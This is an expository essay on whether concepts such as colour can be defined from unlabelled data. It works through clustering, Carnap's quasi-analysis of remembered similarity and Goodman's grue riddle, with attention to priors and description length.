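# Whether concepts can be defined as statistical properties of unlabelled data

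## What it means to recover a concept from unlabelled data

A concept is a way of grouping or describing things that a thinker uses to predict, reason and communicate. People usually learn the words for concepts such as colour, bird and ball from other people. Some philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have held that a concept such as colour corresponds to a statistical pattern in observations, which a learner could find without first learning any words.

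Suppose a machine beside a conveyor belt takes five measurements of each passing object: how much light its surface reflects at long, medium and short wavelengths, its width, and its weight. After a million objects, it has a table of five million numbers and no labels. Colour could stand out in this table in several ways. The light readings might form separate clusters because the factory uses only red and blue paint. The three light readings might vary together, while width and weight vary independently of them. A reading from the left half of an object might predict the reading from the right half. Or colour might be correlated with other properties, as red skin goes with soft flesh in tomatoes. A learner that looks for one of these patterns will not necessarily find the others.

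### The statistical terms

A label is a name or category that someone supplies with an observation, such as the word "red" typed beside a row of the table. Raw data are observations without labels. They still have a format, set by a sensor or a code. In this case, the machine's builder chose to record five numbers, three of them about light.

Zack M. Davis's short story *Feature Selection* (2021) is about how much can depend on the format of the data. A learner wakes to find whole numbers arriving in batches of 671,187. Most are below ten, but they are interrupted by bursts of numbers near 150, 200 or 240. In some batches the bursts keep a constant length, while in others they grow and then shrink. Each batch turns out to be a picture of one coloured shape, sent row by row, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. Bursts of constant length mean that the shape is a square. Red,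 green and blue shapes, however, look alike to the learner, since all three show a number near 200 at every third position and differ only in where the bursts start. The learner tells them apart after a second stream has supplied the colour names, when it thinks to look at the remainder after dividing each burst's starting position by three. The learner in the story therefore relies partly on labels, but the unlabelled numbers also contained a clue. Yellow pixels have high red and green values, so a yellow burst can start only at the first place of a triplet. A learner who thought to tally starting places would have noticed this without any colour names.

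A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible observation. If half the objects on the belt are red cubes and half are blue balls, the distribution assigns 1/2 to each and 0 to blue cubes and red balls. Two variables Y and Z are independent when learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, or equivalently, when P(Y,Z) = P(Y)P(Z) for all their values. Colour and shape are as far from independent as they can be on this belt. They would be independent if all four combinations had probability 1/4.

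Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely and their number is a power of two, it equals the number of yes-or-no questions that settle which one holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, takes a variable X with eight equally likely states, so 3 bits, and a variable Y with four, so 2 bits. If they were independent the pair would have 5 bits. He then supposes that X and Y are always both odd or both even. That leaves sixteen possible pairs, or 4 bits, and the missing bit is the mutual information of X and Y:

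I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1.

Learning either variable removes one bit of uncertainty about the other.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that someone posits to explain patterns in what they observe. Intelligence is the standard example, since psychologists see test scores and infer intelligence from them. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on the work of the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, extends the term to things as ordinary as a ball. A toddler receives a stream of sights and touches and organises it by positing a "ball", a roundish thing that moves as a unit and will probably bounce. But the essay notes that in its most general form a latent variable is "just a statistical property", a way of compressing the data, and many compressions match nothing that a person would recognise as a concept.

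Identifiability means that, under stated assumptions, the data distribution determines the hidden structure except for how its parts are labelled. Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers, and heads come up half the time overall. If each coin is tossed once, both kinds might be fair, or one might land heads 10% of the time and the other 90%, and no amount of data could distinguish these cases. Tossing each coin twice would distinguish them, because 25% of the coins would land heads both times if all were fair, compared with 41% if the two kinds were biased. The data still wouldn't determine which kind to call "kind one", but that label is arbitrary.

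In practice a learner has only a sample from a distribution, so it faces two separate choices. It must choose which of the many distributions that fit the sample holds for objects still to come. It must also choose how to divide that distribution up, which it would have to do even if it already knew the whole distribution. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. For example, after the numbers 2, 4, 8, a learner that favours doubling expects 16, while one that favours steps growing by two expects 14.

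### How strong the claim is

The strongest version of the claim is that the distribution alone determines the concepts, and that any competent learner who knows the distribution will end up with the same ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to this. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant to parts far away from it. He hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones.

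The strongest version cannot be literally true, because a table of probabilities does not specify which patterns to look for. It makes more sense as a bet that all reasonable ways of choosing the patterns would yield the same concepts. Wentworth is optimistic because he thinks natural concepts are roughly discrete, as he explained in a discussion with Davis beneath Davis's essay *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). On his account, the concept of a tree holds the information about particular trees that is relevant to other trees, with as little else as possible, and no other summary that does this is arbitrarily similar to it. If so, two people could settle on the same meaning for "tree" after a handful of examples. But this discreteness is a conjecture about the world, and it could hold for trees and fail for games or debts.

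A more modest version adds a general preference, such as for short descriptions or few latent variables, and holds that the data's distribution and this preference together determine the concepts. The preference can't be specific to colour or birds, or the learner would be given the answer in advance. People may well have preferences that are not general in this way. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connected Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the artificial predicate "grue" with "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". Such a flair might favour the categories that were useful to our ancestors over the simplest ones.

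On the weakest version, the distribution only narrows the candidates, and people choose among them according to their needs. Davis defends a position like this. Dolphins cluster with fish on some characteristics and with other mammals on others, and he sees no contradiction in that. Similarly, 2 belongs with 3 if a decision depends on how large a number is, but with 12,342 if it depends on whether the number is even. Some categories are still better than others. Davis argues that once people have decided what they want to predict, the data determine where the boundary goes. In his example, blue eggs contain vanadium and red cubes do not, so anyone who counts a few of the red cubes as "blue eggs" will drill for vanadium where there is none.

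The discussion so far concerns how a learner might arrive at a concept, not what the concept is. The *Concepts* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) lists three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. A learner could find a concept from data even if the concept is more than a statistical property of that data. In a case from developmental psychology, most people, including children, judge that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. A learner could have discovered dogs through their typical appearance, even though that appearance does not make something a dog.

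Someone who thinks the concept is just the pattern can reply that if the data included DNA and ancestry, the altered animal would be grouped with the dogs again. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from one about the data a learner has to one about all the data anyone could ever collect, and children pass the raccoon test without knowing the animal's DNA. Other concepts are hard to define as patterns for a different reason. The encyclopedia gives the example of chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday, which people understand immediately although such chairs have no typical look or use in common.

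### Concepts as clusters

The simplest proposal is that concepts are clusters of similar things. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, pictures every object as a point in a space with an axis for each of its characteristics, such as mass, volume, shape, surface colour and each base of its DNA. He introduces the idea with colours, described by their amounts of red, green and blue. Blue has the coordinates 0:0:5, blue-green 0:3:2 and red 5:0:0, so the straight-line distance from blue is about 4.2 to blue-green and 7.1 to red. Birds would form a cluster with robins, sparrows and pigeons crowded at the centre, eagles and falcons close by, and penguins and ostriches further out. In Yudkowsky's account, the cluster exists first and people form the category "bird" by observing it.

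Treating a concept as a cluster fits what psychologists know about categories. According to prototype theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Wittgenstein and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the relevant properties, and no single property need be essential. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit. Distance from the centre of a cluster explains these findings, while a list of necessary and sufficient conditions does not.

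The groups a learner finds depend on how distance is measured. Suppose the machine by the conveyor belt now takes only a colour reading and a size, and four objects come past at (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3). Objects with the same colour reading are 3 apart, objects of the same size are 4 apart, and objects that differ in both are 5 apart. A learner who pairs the objects that are closest together will pair them by colour. Now suppose the builder marks size in units half as long, which doubles every size value without changing the objects. The points become (0,0), (0,6), (4,0) and (4,6). Objects of the same colour are now 6 apart and objects of the same size are still 4 apart, so the learner pairs them by size.

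The builder can get the same result without changing the units, by entering size in two columns instead of one. The distance between objects of the same colour then grows from 3 to √18, about 4.2, which is more than 4. Yudkowsky's space has the same problem, since he allows redundant axes such as mass, volume and density together. His bird example avoids it only because he chooses a distance that matches the similarity humans perceive as closely as possible. That is reasonable in an essay about how words work, but it is no evidence that a learner could find the birds unaided, because the distance already depends on human judgement.

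Readers pressed him on the point later that month, in the comments on *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*. He mentioned a standard trick, which is to rescale every axis so that its values have a standard deviation of 1, but called it ad hoc. This puts the four objects at the corners of a square, which gives the learner no reason to prefer either pairing. A commenter in LessWrong's 2012 rerun of the essay preferred to give every axis the same overall range and thought the options "equally arbitrary". Matching the scales also doesn't settle how to combine the axes. Another reader asked whether (2,2,2) is closer to (1,1,1) than (4,1,1) is. It is closer in a straight line, at a distance of about 1.7 rather than 3. If distance is the sum of the differences along each axis, both points are 3 away.

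Yudkowsky's better reply was that a boundary may not need a distance at all. In the essay on mutual information itself he invents the word "wiggin" for people with green eyes and black hair. The word is worth having if the two traits occur together more often than chance would have it, or if wiggins share some further trait, such as a taste for ketchup. In one of his worked examples, one value has probability 1/4 and another 3/8. Independence would give the combination a probability of 6/64, but it turns up with probability 8/64, so seeing either is evidence for the other. Units no longer matter here, since a change from inches to centimetres leaves every probability where it was. (Colour, awkwardly, may fall outside this account: Yudkowsky makes a possible exception for very primitive words like "red", which report a sensation and do not bundle several properties together.)

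The choice of variables still matters. In the example of the four objects, colour and size are independent if all four objects are equally likely, so they share no information. If the machine instead records the sum and the difference of the two readings, the sums are 0, 3, 4 and 7 and the corresponding differences are 0, −3, 4 and 1. The sum and the difference then determine each other, so they share two bits. Independence therefore depends on both the distribution and how it is divided into variables, or factorised.

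Wentworth raised a similar complaint with Davis in the discussion beneath *Unnatural Categories*. He wrote that there is no canonical thingspace with the features already marked along its axes, and that working out which features to use is most of the problem. In his view, "cluster" stands for conditional independence, which means that once the learner knows a cluster's summary statistics, its members carry no more information about one another. For a bell-shaped cluster, those statistics are the mean and variance.

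Davis answered with ten pairs of numbers drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve. He could see how a program might find the curve and treat it as a new concept, but not how it would learn that its data came in pairs. A camera produces a long sequence of pixel values, and something has to turn these into features before clustering can begin. Davis asked whether it was really enough to try transformations of the pixels until patterns of conditional independence appeared.

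The reply was roughly yes. The learner looks for features that make the pixels conditionally independent, then for higher-level features that do the same for those features, and so on. Another participant suspected that people have many built-in rules about which features to look for, and gave the example of pi-GAN, an image-generating network that learns three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures. It can do so because its designers built in the assumption that pictures come from three-dimensional scenes, and even then the pictures have to be unusually well behaved. The search for conditional independence also starts from pixels, which are variables that a camera maker chose. Pixels can be transformed in endless ways, so the learner needs some order in which to try the transformations.

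## Carnap's construction of colour from remembered similarity

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define colour from experiences that, unlike the pixels a learner receives, are not already divided into variables. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (Carnap, 1928), which philosophers usually call the *Aufbau* after its German title, he set out to define the concepts of every science from one person's experiences and a single relation between them. Colour is among the first concepts he defines, and the definition mentions no colours or colour words.

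Carnap wrote in §143 of the *Aufbau* that his construction gives the logical structure of cognition and does not depict the actual process, so the book is not a theory of learning. It still bears on learning, because if colour can be defined from a list of which experiences are similar, anyone who has that list has enough information to find colour.

### Experiences without parts

Carnap's elements are "elementary experiences", each of which is everything a person is conscious of at a given moment, including the whole visual field, sounds and feelings. He treats them as having no parts, so seeing a blue patch while hearing a bell is at first just "experience 17". He took this starting point from Gestalt psychology, which held that people hear a chord before they pick out its tones.

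The one relation, recollection of similarity, holds between an earlier experience x and a later experience y if the person remembers x as similar to y in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* supplement gives the example of a dark blue patch in the upper left of the visual field and, later, a light blue patch further down on the left. The relation does not record the respect in which the two experiences are similar, and it would hold equally if they shared a similar sound or mood. Carnap then drops the order in time and counts every experience as similar to itself, which leaves only a list of pairs.

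This basis is small, but it already includes the results of processing by the eye and brain. The person must be able to notice that dark blue resembles light blue before the list can be made and the construction can begin.

### Finding colours in a list of pairs

Carnap called his method quasi-analysis because it gives experiences the equivalent of components without dividing them. He developed it in a 1923 manuscript, published in English as *Quasi-analysis* (2022). The method's central notion is the similarity circle, a set of experiences that are all similar to one another, with no experience outside the set similar to every member.

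Suppose a person has five experiences, each containing one or two colours and nothing else, and two experiences are similar if they share a colour.

| Experience | Colours in it | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 2 |
| 2 | red, green | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | green | 2, 4 |
| 4 | green, blue | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | blue | 4 |

If the middle column is covered, five pairs of similar experiences remain: 1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. Experiences 2, 3 and 4 are all similar to one another, and neither 1 nor 5 is similar to all three, so {2,3,4} is a similarity circle. The only others are {1,2} and {4,5}. Uncovering the column shows that {2,3,4} contains exactly the experiences with green, {1,2} those with red and {4,5} those with blue. Saying that experience 2 has a red component means that it belongs to {1,2}.

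Carnap's example has twelve sounds, some single tones and some chords, and a list of the 32 pairs that have a tone in common. The list yields seven similarity circles. Five of them correspond to the tones c, d, f, g and a. In each of the other two, every pair of sounds has a tone in common, but no single tone is in all of them. Carnap removes these two with a requirement of economy, which excludes any circle not needed to account for a similar pair. The method misses a sixth tone, e, because every chord that contains e also contains c.

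Real colours are more complicated, since dark blue resembles light blue without being the same colour. A similarity circle in the *Aufbau* therefore covers a region of neighbouring shades, and Carnap needs a second step to pick out single shades. Suppose each experience contains one of six hues that form a ring (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple), and each hue resembles only itself and its two neighbours. One similarity circle then contains the red and orange experiences, the next contains the orange and yellow ones, and so on around the ring. The orange experiences are those that belong to both the first and second circles.

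Carnap calls the result a quality class. On his definition, a quality class lies wholly inside every similarity circle that contains a considerable part of it, and for every experience outside the class, some circle contains the whole class but not that experience.

### Telling vision from the other senses

Quality classes can resemble one another. A chain of small resemblances leads from red through purple to blue, but no such chain leads from a colour to a sound. Carnap therefore groups together all the quality classes that such chains connect, and each group is one of the senses.

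Carnap distinguishes vision from the other senses by defining it as the sense whose qualities have five dimensions (§86 and §115). Two are for the place in the visual field, and three are for the hue, saturation and brightness of the colour there. He illustrates this kind of definition in §14 with a map of the Eurasian railways that shows the lines and stations but no names. A reader could identify a junction by counting the lines that meet there and the stops to the next junction on each. If two stations matched in all these respects, the reader could not tell them apart from the map. A colour might be identified in the same way by its relations to other colours, and researchers have since tested whether those relations are enough.

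In his 1961 preface to the second edition, Carnap said that the number five rests on biological and psychological laws that hold for people with normal colour vision. The visual sense of someone whose colours varied in only two ways would have four dimensions, so it would not meet the definition.

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Nelson Goodman identified a more basic fault in Carnap's construction. By the standard definition of dimension, a line has one dimension because separate points can bound a small stretch of it, and a surface has two because bounding a small patch takes a curve. Carnap assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences. In a finite collection, each point is already separate from the rest, so every sense has dimension 0 by this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hannes Leitgeb showed in 2011 that a different notion of dimension solves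 the problem if the construction also starts from a different basis.

### Separating colours from places

A quality class in vision is still a colour at a place, such as red on the left. Carnap constructs the places first, using the fact that a place shows only one colour at a time, while a colour can fill several places at once.

A person whose visual field had just two places, and who had seen all four combinations of red and blue, would have seen red-left together with red-right and with blue-right, but never with blue-left. Likewise, red-right would never have occurred with blue-right. These two pairs of qualities that exclude each other are the two places. Carnap next works out which places are neighbours and matches qualities between neighbouring places by their similarity. A colour is the class of all the qualities connected by a chain of such matches.

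This step also requires experiences in which the two places have the same colour. If they had always differed in colour, red-left would never have occurred with red-right either. The qualities that exclude each other would then form pairs by colour as well as by place, and the pattern of exclusions would not determine which pairs were the places.

### Companionship and imperfect community

Goodman also raised two objections to quasi-analysis itself. One is the companionship difficulty, which occurs when one quality never appears without another. Suppose a person sees green only when red is also present. Experience 1 contains red, 2 and 3 contain red and green, 4 contains red and blue, and 5 contains blue. The first four all contain red, so the similarity circles are {1,2,3,4} and {4,5}. Experiences 2 and 3 do not form a separate circle, because 1 and 4 are similar to both. Quasi-analysis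 therefore fails to identify green and gives experiences 1 and 2 the same description.

The tone e disappeared from Carnap's chords for the same reason. He accepted the loss in 1923 because he wanted the analysis to include nothing about the sounds that wasn't in the list. That is consistent, but the list omits something the person could have noticed. Experience 2 resembles experience 3 in two respects and experience 1 in only one, and a relation that either holds or doesn't can't represent this difference.

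The other objection is the difficulty of imperfect community. It arises if we add to the table a sixth experience that contains red and blue. Experiences 2 and 4 are similar because both contain green, 4 and 6 because both contain blue, and 2 and 6 because both contain red. We then get the correct circles for the three colours, {1,2,6}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, but also a fourth, {2,4,6}, whose members have no one colour in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement works through a case with the same structure.

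The result is worse if red-green, green-blue and red-blue are the only experiences. All three are similar to one another, so they form a single circle that corresponds to no colour, and red, green and blue are all lost. The list of pairs would be exactly the same if all three experiences contained yellow and had nothing else in common. No method that uses only the list could tell these two situations apart. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Thomas Mormann interprets such failures as a kind of underdetermination, as when different scientific theories fit the same observations equally well. On this reading, the failures are due less to quasi-analysis than to how little information the list contains.

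### When the method works

In the simple version, where similar experiences share exactly the same quality, the similarity circles match the qualities if and only if two conditions hold. First, no quality may occur only where some other quality also occurs. Second, whenever several experiences are all similar to one another, they must all share at least one quality.

Bertrand Russell had used a similar construction to define moments of time from overlapping events. There the second condition holds automatically, because if several stretches of time all overlap one another, they share some moment. Colours don't line up in this way. Leitgeb's *A New Analysis of Quasianalysis* (2007) established conditions under which the method succeeds. According to the encyclopedia, his theorems also imply that people with realistic experiences would probably run into imperfect communities. Each experience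 is a whole moment of consciousness, so one moment might have a bell in common with a second, the second a smell of coffee with a third, and the third a patch of blue with the first.

Carnap had already noticed such difficulties. He wrote in §70 that they would not matter for someone whose experiences were numerous and varied enough. In §81 he added that where quasi-analysis failed, real cognition "would also not lead to normal results".

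The appeal to variety is a good answer to companionship, since one sight of green without red removes the obstacle, but it is a poor answer to imperfect community. The five experiences in the table gave the right colours until a more varied sixth was added. No later experience can correct the error, because experiences 2, 4 and 6 will always be similar to one another, and some similarity circle will therefore always contain all three.

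Carnap's requirement of economy does better because it removes {2,4,6}, whose pairs all occur in the correct circles already. It keeps the correct circles because each colour occurs alone in one experience. Anything similar to experience 1 must contain red, so the only circle containing experience 1 is the class of red experiences. The same holds for any number of colours, as long as each one occurs alone at least once and also occurs in some other experience. However, a whole moment of consciousness hardly ever contains only one quality.

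By 1961 Carnap thought using a single basic relation was "too artificial". He preferred to start from items such as a red of a certain type at a certain place and time, and from several relations, including closeness in the visual field and similarity of colour. This would avoid some of the trouble with quality classes. But it would also give up much of what made the original attempt interesting, because it would assume similarity of colour from the start.

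Even the original attempt assumes that remembered similarity is the right relation. In §§153–155 Carnap tried to remove this assumption too, by defining the relation through its structure alone. But other relations have the same structure. Swapping experiences 1 and 3 in the list of five pairs gives 2–3, 1–2, 2–4, 1–4 and 4–5. This list has the same structure as the old one, but it yields the circle {1,2,4}, whose members have no colour in common.

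Carnap saw the problem and added another basic term, "founded", for relations that correspond to something a person can experience as natural. He suggested that "founded" might be a term of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects this because logical terms should not distinguish between relations with the same structure. The construction of colour therefore still needs a distinction between natural and artificial relations that the structure of the data does not provide. Goodman's later riddle about "grue" raised a similar difficulty for predicates.

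## Goodman's grue and the choice of predicates

Nelson Goodman, who also found the gaps in Carnap's construction, published his riddle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). It concerns predicates, terms such as "green" that are true of some things and false of others. Most people accept that a long, unbroken run of green emeralds is evidence that all emeralds are green. Goodman showed that this reasoning leads to contradictory predictions unless something limits the predicates people may use in it.

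### The definition of grue

Goodman's predicates "grue" and "bleen" depend on a future time t, such as the start of 2050. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. It is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. An object does not have to change colour to be grue. A blue sapphire that stays buried until 2060 is grue, and so is a green emerald that a jeweller examined last week. Many later authors use a version in which a grue object turns from green to blue at t, and some replies to Goodman work against only one of the two versions.

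If every emerald examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue. The same stones therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", with equally many instances and no exceptions to either. But an emerald first dug up in 2051 should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

So far this is an old worry. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* (Norton, 2006) points out that Hume had already remarked that bread might stop nourishing people, and that in 1874 Jevons gave examples of number patterns that hold for a while and then fail. Goodman added an answer to the obvious complaint that grue is an artificial predicate because its definition mentions a time.

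Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green in terms of them. For this speaker, a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. This definition has the same form as the definition of grue, including the reference to t. Carnap suggested that predicates fit for prediction are purely qualitative and don't refer to particular times, but the grue speaker can claim that grue meets this condition and green does not. Other critics objected that there are infinitely many grues, one for each choice of t. According to *The New Riddle of Induction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, this objection also fails, because the grue speaker can construct infinitely many greens.

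### Two problems in one riddle

The table shows how the words apply to green and blue things.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

All the evidence available before 2050 comes from the left-hand column, and it does not determine what is in the right-hand column. The first problem is therefore how to choose among the distributions that fit the sample.

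The second problem remains even if there is nothing left to predict. If a learner knows the whole distribution, and emeralds are green in both columns, the learner could write "emeralds are green" or "emeralds are grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". Both descriptions imply the same colour for every emerald, so no observation could favour one over the other. The learner still has to decide whether to use green or grue as the concept.

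Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. A person might be certain that green is the better concept and still wonder whether the emeralds of 2051 will be blue. Goodman (1984) distinguished the rightness of a category from the truth of a prediction. He wrote that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false, but that wrong categories make an inductive argument invalid "no matter how true the conclusion".

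### Counting the predicates

The table has two yes-or-no properties: whether a thing is green rather than blue, and whether someone examines it before t. (The second property could instead be whether the thing has a certain symbol printed on it.) Together they allow four kinds of thing. A predicate can apply or not apply to each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible predicates. In general, n yes-or-no properties allow 2ⁿ kinds and 2^(2ⁿ) predicates.

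Of the sixteen predicates, one applies to nothing, four apply to one kind each, six to two kinds, four to three kinds, and one to everything. The six that apply to two kinds are green, blue, examined before t, not examined before t, grue and bleen. Since green and grue apply to the same number of kinds, counting alone can't show that green is more basic.

The number of possible concepts grows very quickly as properties are added. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Yudkowsky borrows an example from a machine-learning textbook, in which a program must learn which days are good for tennis. Each day has a sky (three possible values) and a temperature, humidity and wind (two each). That makes 24 kinds of day and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts, or ways to divide the days into good and bad. With forty yes-or-no properties, there would be about a trillion kinds of day,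 and the number of concepts would be 2 to the power of that number.

A program that gives all these concepts equal weight cannot learn from examples. With two properties, each labelled example of a new kind rules out half of the remaining concepts, so the sixteen become eight, then four, then two. After three different examples, the two remaining concepts classify the fourth, unseen kind of thing differently. The program can therefore identify the right concept only after seeing all four kinds, when there are no unseen kinds left to predict.

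The textbook's program avoids this by considering only concepts that require particular values for some properties and ignore the others, such as "warm and humid". There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 of these, or 109 counting the concept that applies to no day. Even with forty yes-or-no properties, about 64 well-chosen examples would be enough to find the right concept. However, the program can never learn "sunny or warm", because that concept isn't on its list. Yudkowsky considers learning "nearly all inductive bias", because this restriction eliminates far more concepts than the evidence does.

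Defining similarity by the number of shared predicates has the same difficulty. Satosi Watanabe proved that if all predicates count equally, any two distinct kinds of thing share as many predicates as any other two. With n binary features there are 2ⁿ possible kinds. A predicate that is true of two of them can include or exclude each of the other 2ⁿ − 2, so every pair shares 2^(2ⁿ − 2) predicates. Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two different swans.

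For n = 2 the number is four. A green thing examined before t and a green thing not examined before t share the predicates "green", "green or examined before t", "green or not examined before t", and the predicate that applies to everything. If the second thing is blue instead, the two share "grue", "green or not examined before t", "blue or examined before t", and the predicate that applies to everything. Calling the two green things more alike requires giving "green" more weight than "grue". Most replies to Goodman are proposals about where this weight comes from.

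### Prior probabilities

One proposal is that the weight comes from a prior, the probability a person gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Dagher's student essay *A Phenomenological Approach to the Bayesian Grue Problem* explains why a prior is unavoidable. Whether all emeralds are green or all are grue, the ones people examine before t are certain to look green. The evidence has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so it can't change their relative probability. Someone who at first considers the green hypothesis a thousand times as probable as the grue one will still do so after seeing a million green emeralds.

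Neth's *Gruesome predictions* (2026) shows how priors affect predictions in a case with only two emeralds. An emerald is grue here if it is first and green, or second and blue. GB means a green emerald followed by a blue one. The table gives three priors and, for each, the probability that the second emerald is green given that the first is green.

| Equal probability for each | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second green, given first green |
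|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors look impartial, and each gives the first emerald an even chance of being green. With the first prior, a person learns nothing, so after 99 of 100 emeralds have turned out green, the last is still as likely to be blue as green. The second prior produces ordinary learning. With the third, a green emerald makes the next one less likely to be green, because the person is learning about grue.

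Statisticians often justify the second prior by exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. With three emeralds, this rules out the grue prior, which gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12, although both sequences have one green emerald and two blue ones. But as Neth points out, a grue speaker can require instead that the order of grue and bleen not affect the probability. The grue prior meets this requirement, but the green prior doesn't.

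He then considers a reason for preferring the ordinary assumption, one that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. If a person picks emeralds at random, and their colours do not depend on when anyone looks at them, the order in which they are picked is unrelated to their colours. Suppose a drawer holds ten emeralds and someone takes out five without looking. For all ten to be grue in Goodman's sense, the five in the person's hand must be green and the five in the drawer blue. If the drawer began with five of each colour, the chance of picking exactly the green ones is only 1 in 252.

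This is a good argument against Goodman's own version, as long as looking at an emerald doesn't affect its colour. The grue speaker would assume instead that looking doesn't affect whether a thing is grue, which implies that a blue emerald in the drawer would have been green if someone had picked it. The argument doesn't work against the version in which emeralds turn blue at t, because all ten would be green when anyone drew them. Neth ends by describing the subjectivist view, on which the two assumptions are different judgements about how to learn from experience and there is no objective way to choose between them.

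Priors address the first problem, but can do so only by specifying in advance which regularities to expect. Dagher gives a case in which a general claim gains support but a prediction does not. Suppose someone fills a bag with ten marbles, drawing each independently from a supply with equal numbers of four colours. The chance that all ten are red is about one in a million. After nine marbles turn out to be red, it rises to 1/4 because only one is left to check, but the chance that this last marble is red was 1/4 all along. Nine green emeralds are evidence about the colour of the tenth only if there is some reason that emeralds share a colour.

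### Short descriptions

Another common suggestion is to give shorter hypotheses a higher prior. One reader of *The New Riddle of Induction* thought that writing green and grue as computer programs would make it obvious that grue is more contrived. The author replied that a programmer who perceived the world in terms of grue would also write a simple program, and would be surprised only after t.

The mathematics of description length bears out part of this reply. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

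K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The constant c is the length of a program in A that can run programs written in B. It doesn't depend on x, so the choice of language makes little difference for long enough data, but it can matter for short hypotheses such as those about emeralds. Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits in one language and "all emeralds are grue" takes 40, because it has to specify t. If each extra bit halves the prior, the green hypothesis starts out about a billion times as probable. In a language that has grue as a basic word, the lengths and the odds could be reversed, which is consistent with the theorem whenever c is at least 30.

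A language that favours grue can delay agreement for a long time, but not permanently, provided that its speaker gives some prior probability to emeralds staying green. Suppose someone gives a prior of 1/2 to emeralds staying green, 1/4 to the first blue one turning up in year 1, 1/8 to year 2, and so on, so that the probabilities add up to 1. After ten years of green emeralds, the probability that they will stay green is 1024/1025, because the later dates had little prior probability. A person whose language made year 20 special could give most of the prior to a change in that year and would go on expecting it until then. But a green emerald in year 20 would refute that hypothesis and leave this person with much the same expectations as everyone else.

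Description length does better on the second problem. A grue speaker who knows the whole distribution and wants to describe a hundred kinds of green thing, such as emeralds, grass and limes, must write "grue if someone examines it before t, and bleen otherwise" for each one. If the extra words take 30 bits, the hundred descriptions need 3,000 extra bits. Defining "green" once takes about 30 bits, and each description can then use the new word. In a world with enough kinds of green thing, the shortest description therefore uses green whichever language the learner started with. This saving appears only in data from both sides of t, because before t all hundred kinds are simply grue and the speaker doesn't need another word.

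The distribution contains everything needed for prediction, but Yudkowsky argues that someone who knew it would still need to draw boundaries, because no mind is large enough to work without short descriptions. Some of his readers thought that people's interests mattered too. One imagined a vanadium collector who could carry only small rocks. This collector could use a word for small rocks containing vanadium, even if a rock's size had nothing to do with its vanadium content. The word would shorten the collector's reports but would be of no use to someone who could also carry large rocks.

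### Entrenchment and innate similarity

Goodman's own solution was to choose the hypothesis with the better entrenched predicate when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict. A predicate is entrenched if people have often used it, or another term for the same things, to make predictions from past cases. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none.

Goodman's rule of preferring entrenched predicates plausibly describes what careful people do. The record of earlier predictions determines which predicates to use, and these determine the new prediction. But in a community that had always talked about grue, the rule would favour grue. Also, a learner that starts with unlabelled data has no record of earlier predictions to consult when it chooses its first predicates. Entrenchment could help to explain why people keep a concept, but not how a learner could find one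 in raw data.

Quine explained the first choice of predicates by an innate sense of similarity. Green emeralds look alike to people, while a green emerald and a blue one do not, even if both are grue. Quine connected this with Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, should support it too. Quine answered that a predicate can be projectible, meaning that its observed instances support predictions about new ones, even if its negation is not. Black things may form a kind, but non-black things, such as green leaves and white shoes, do not. So a learner who can divide things in two has not necessarily found two concepts.

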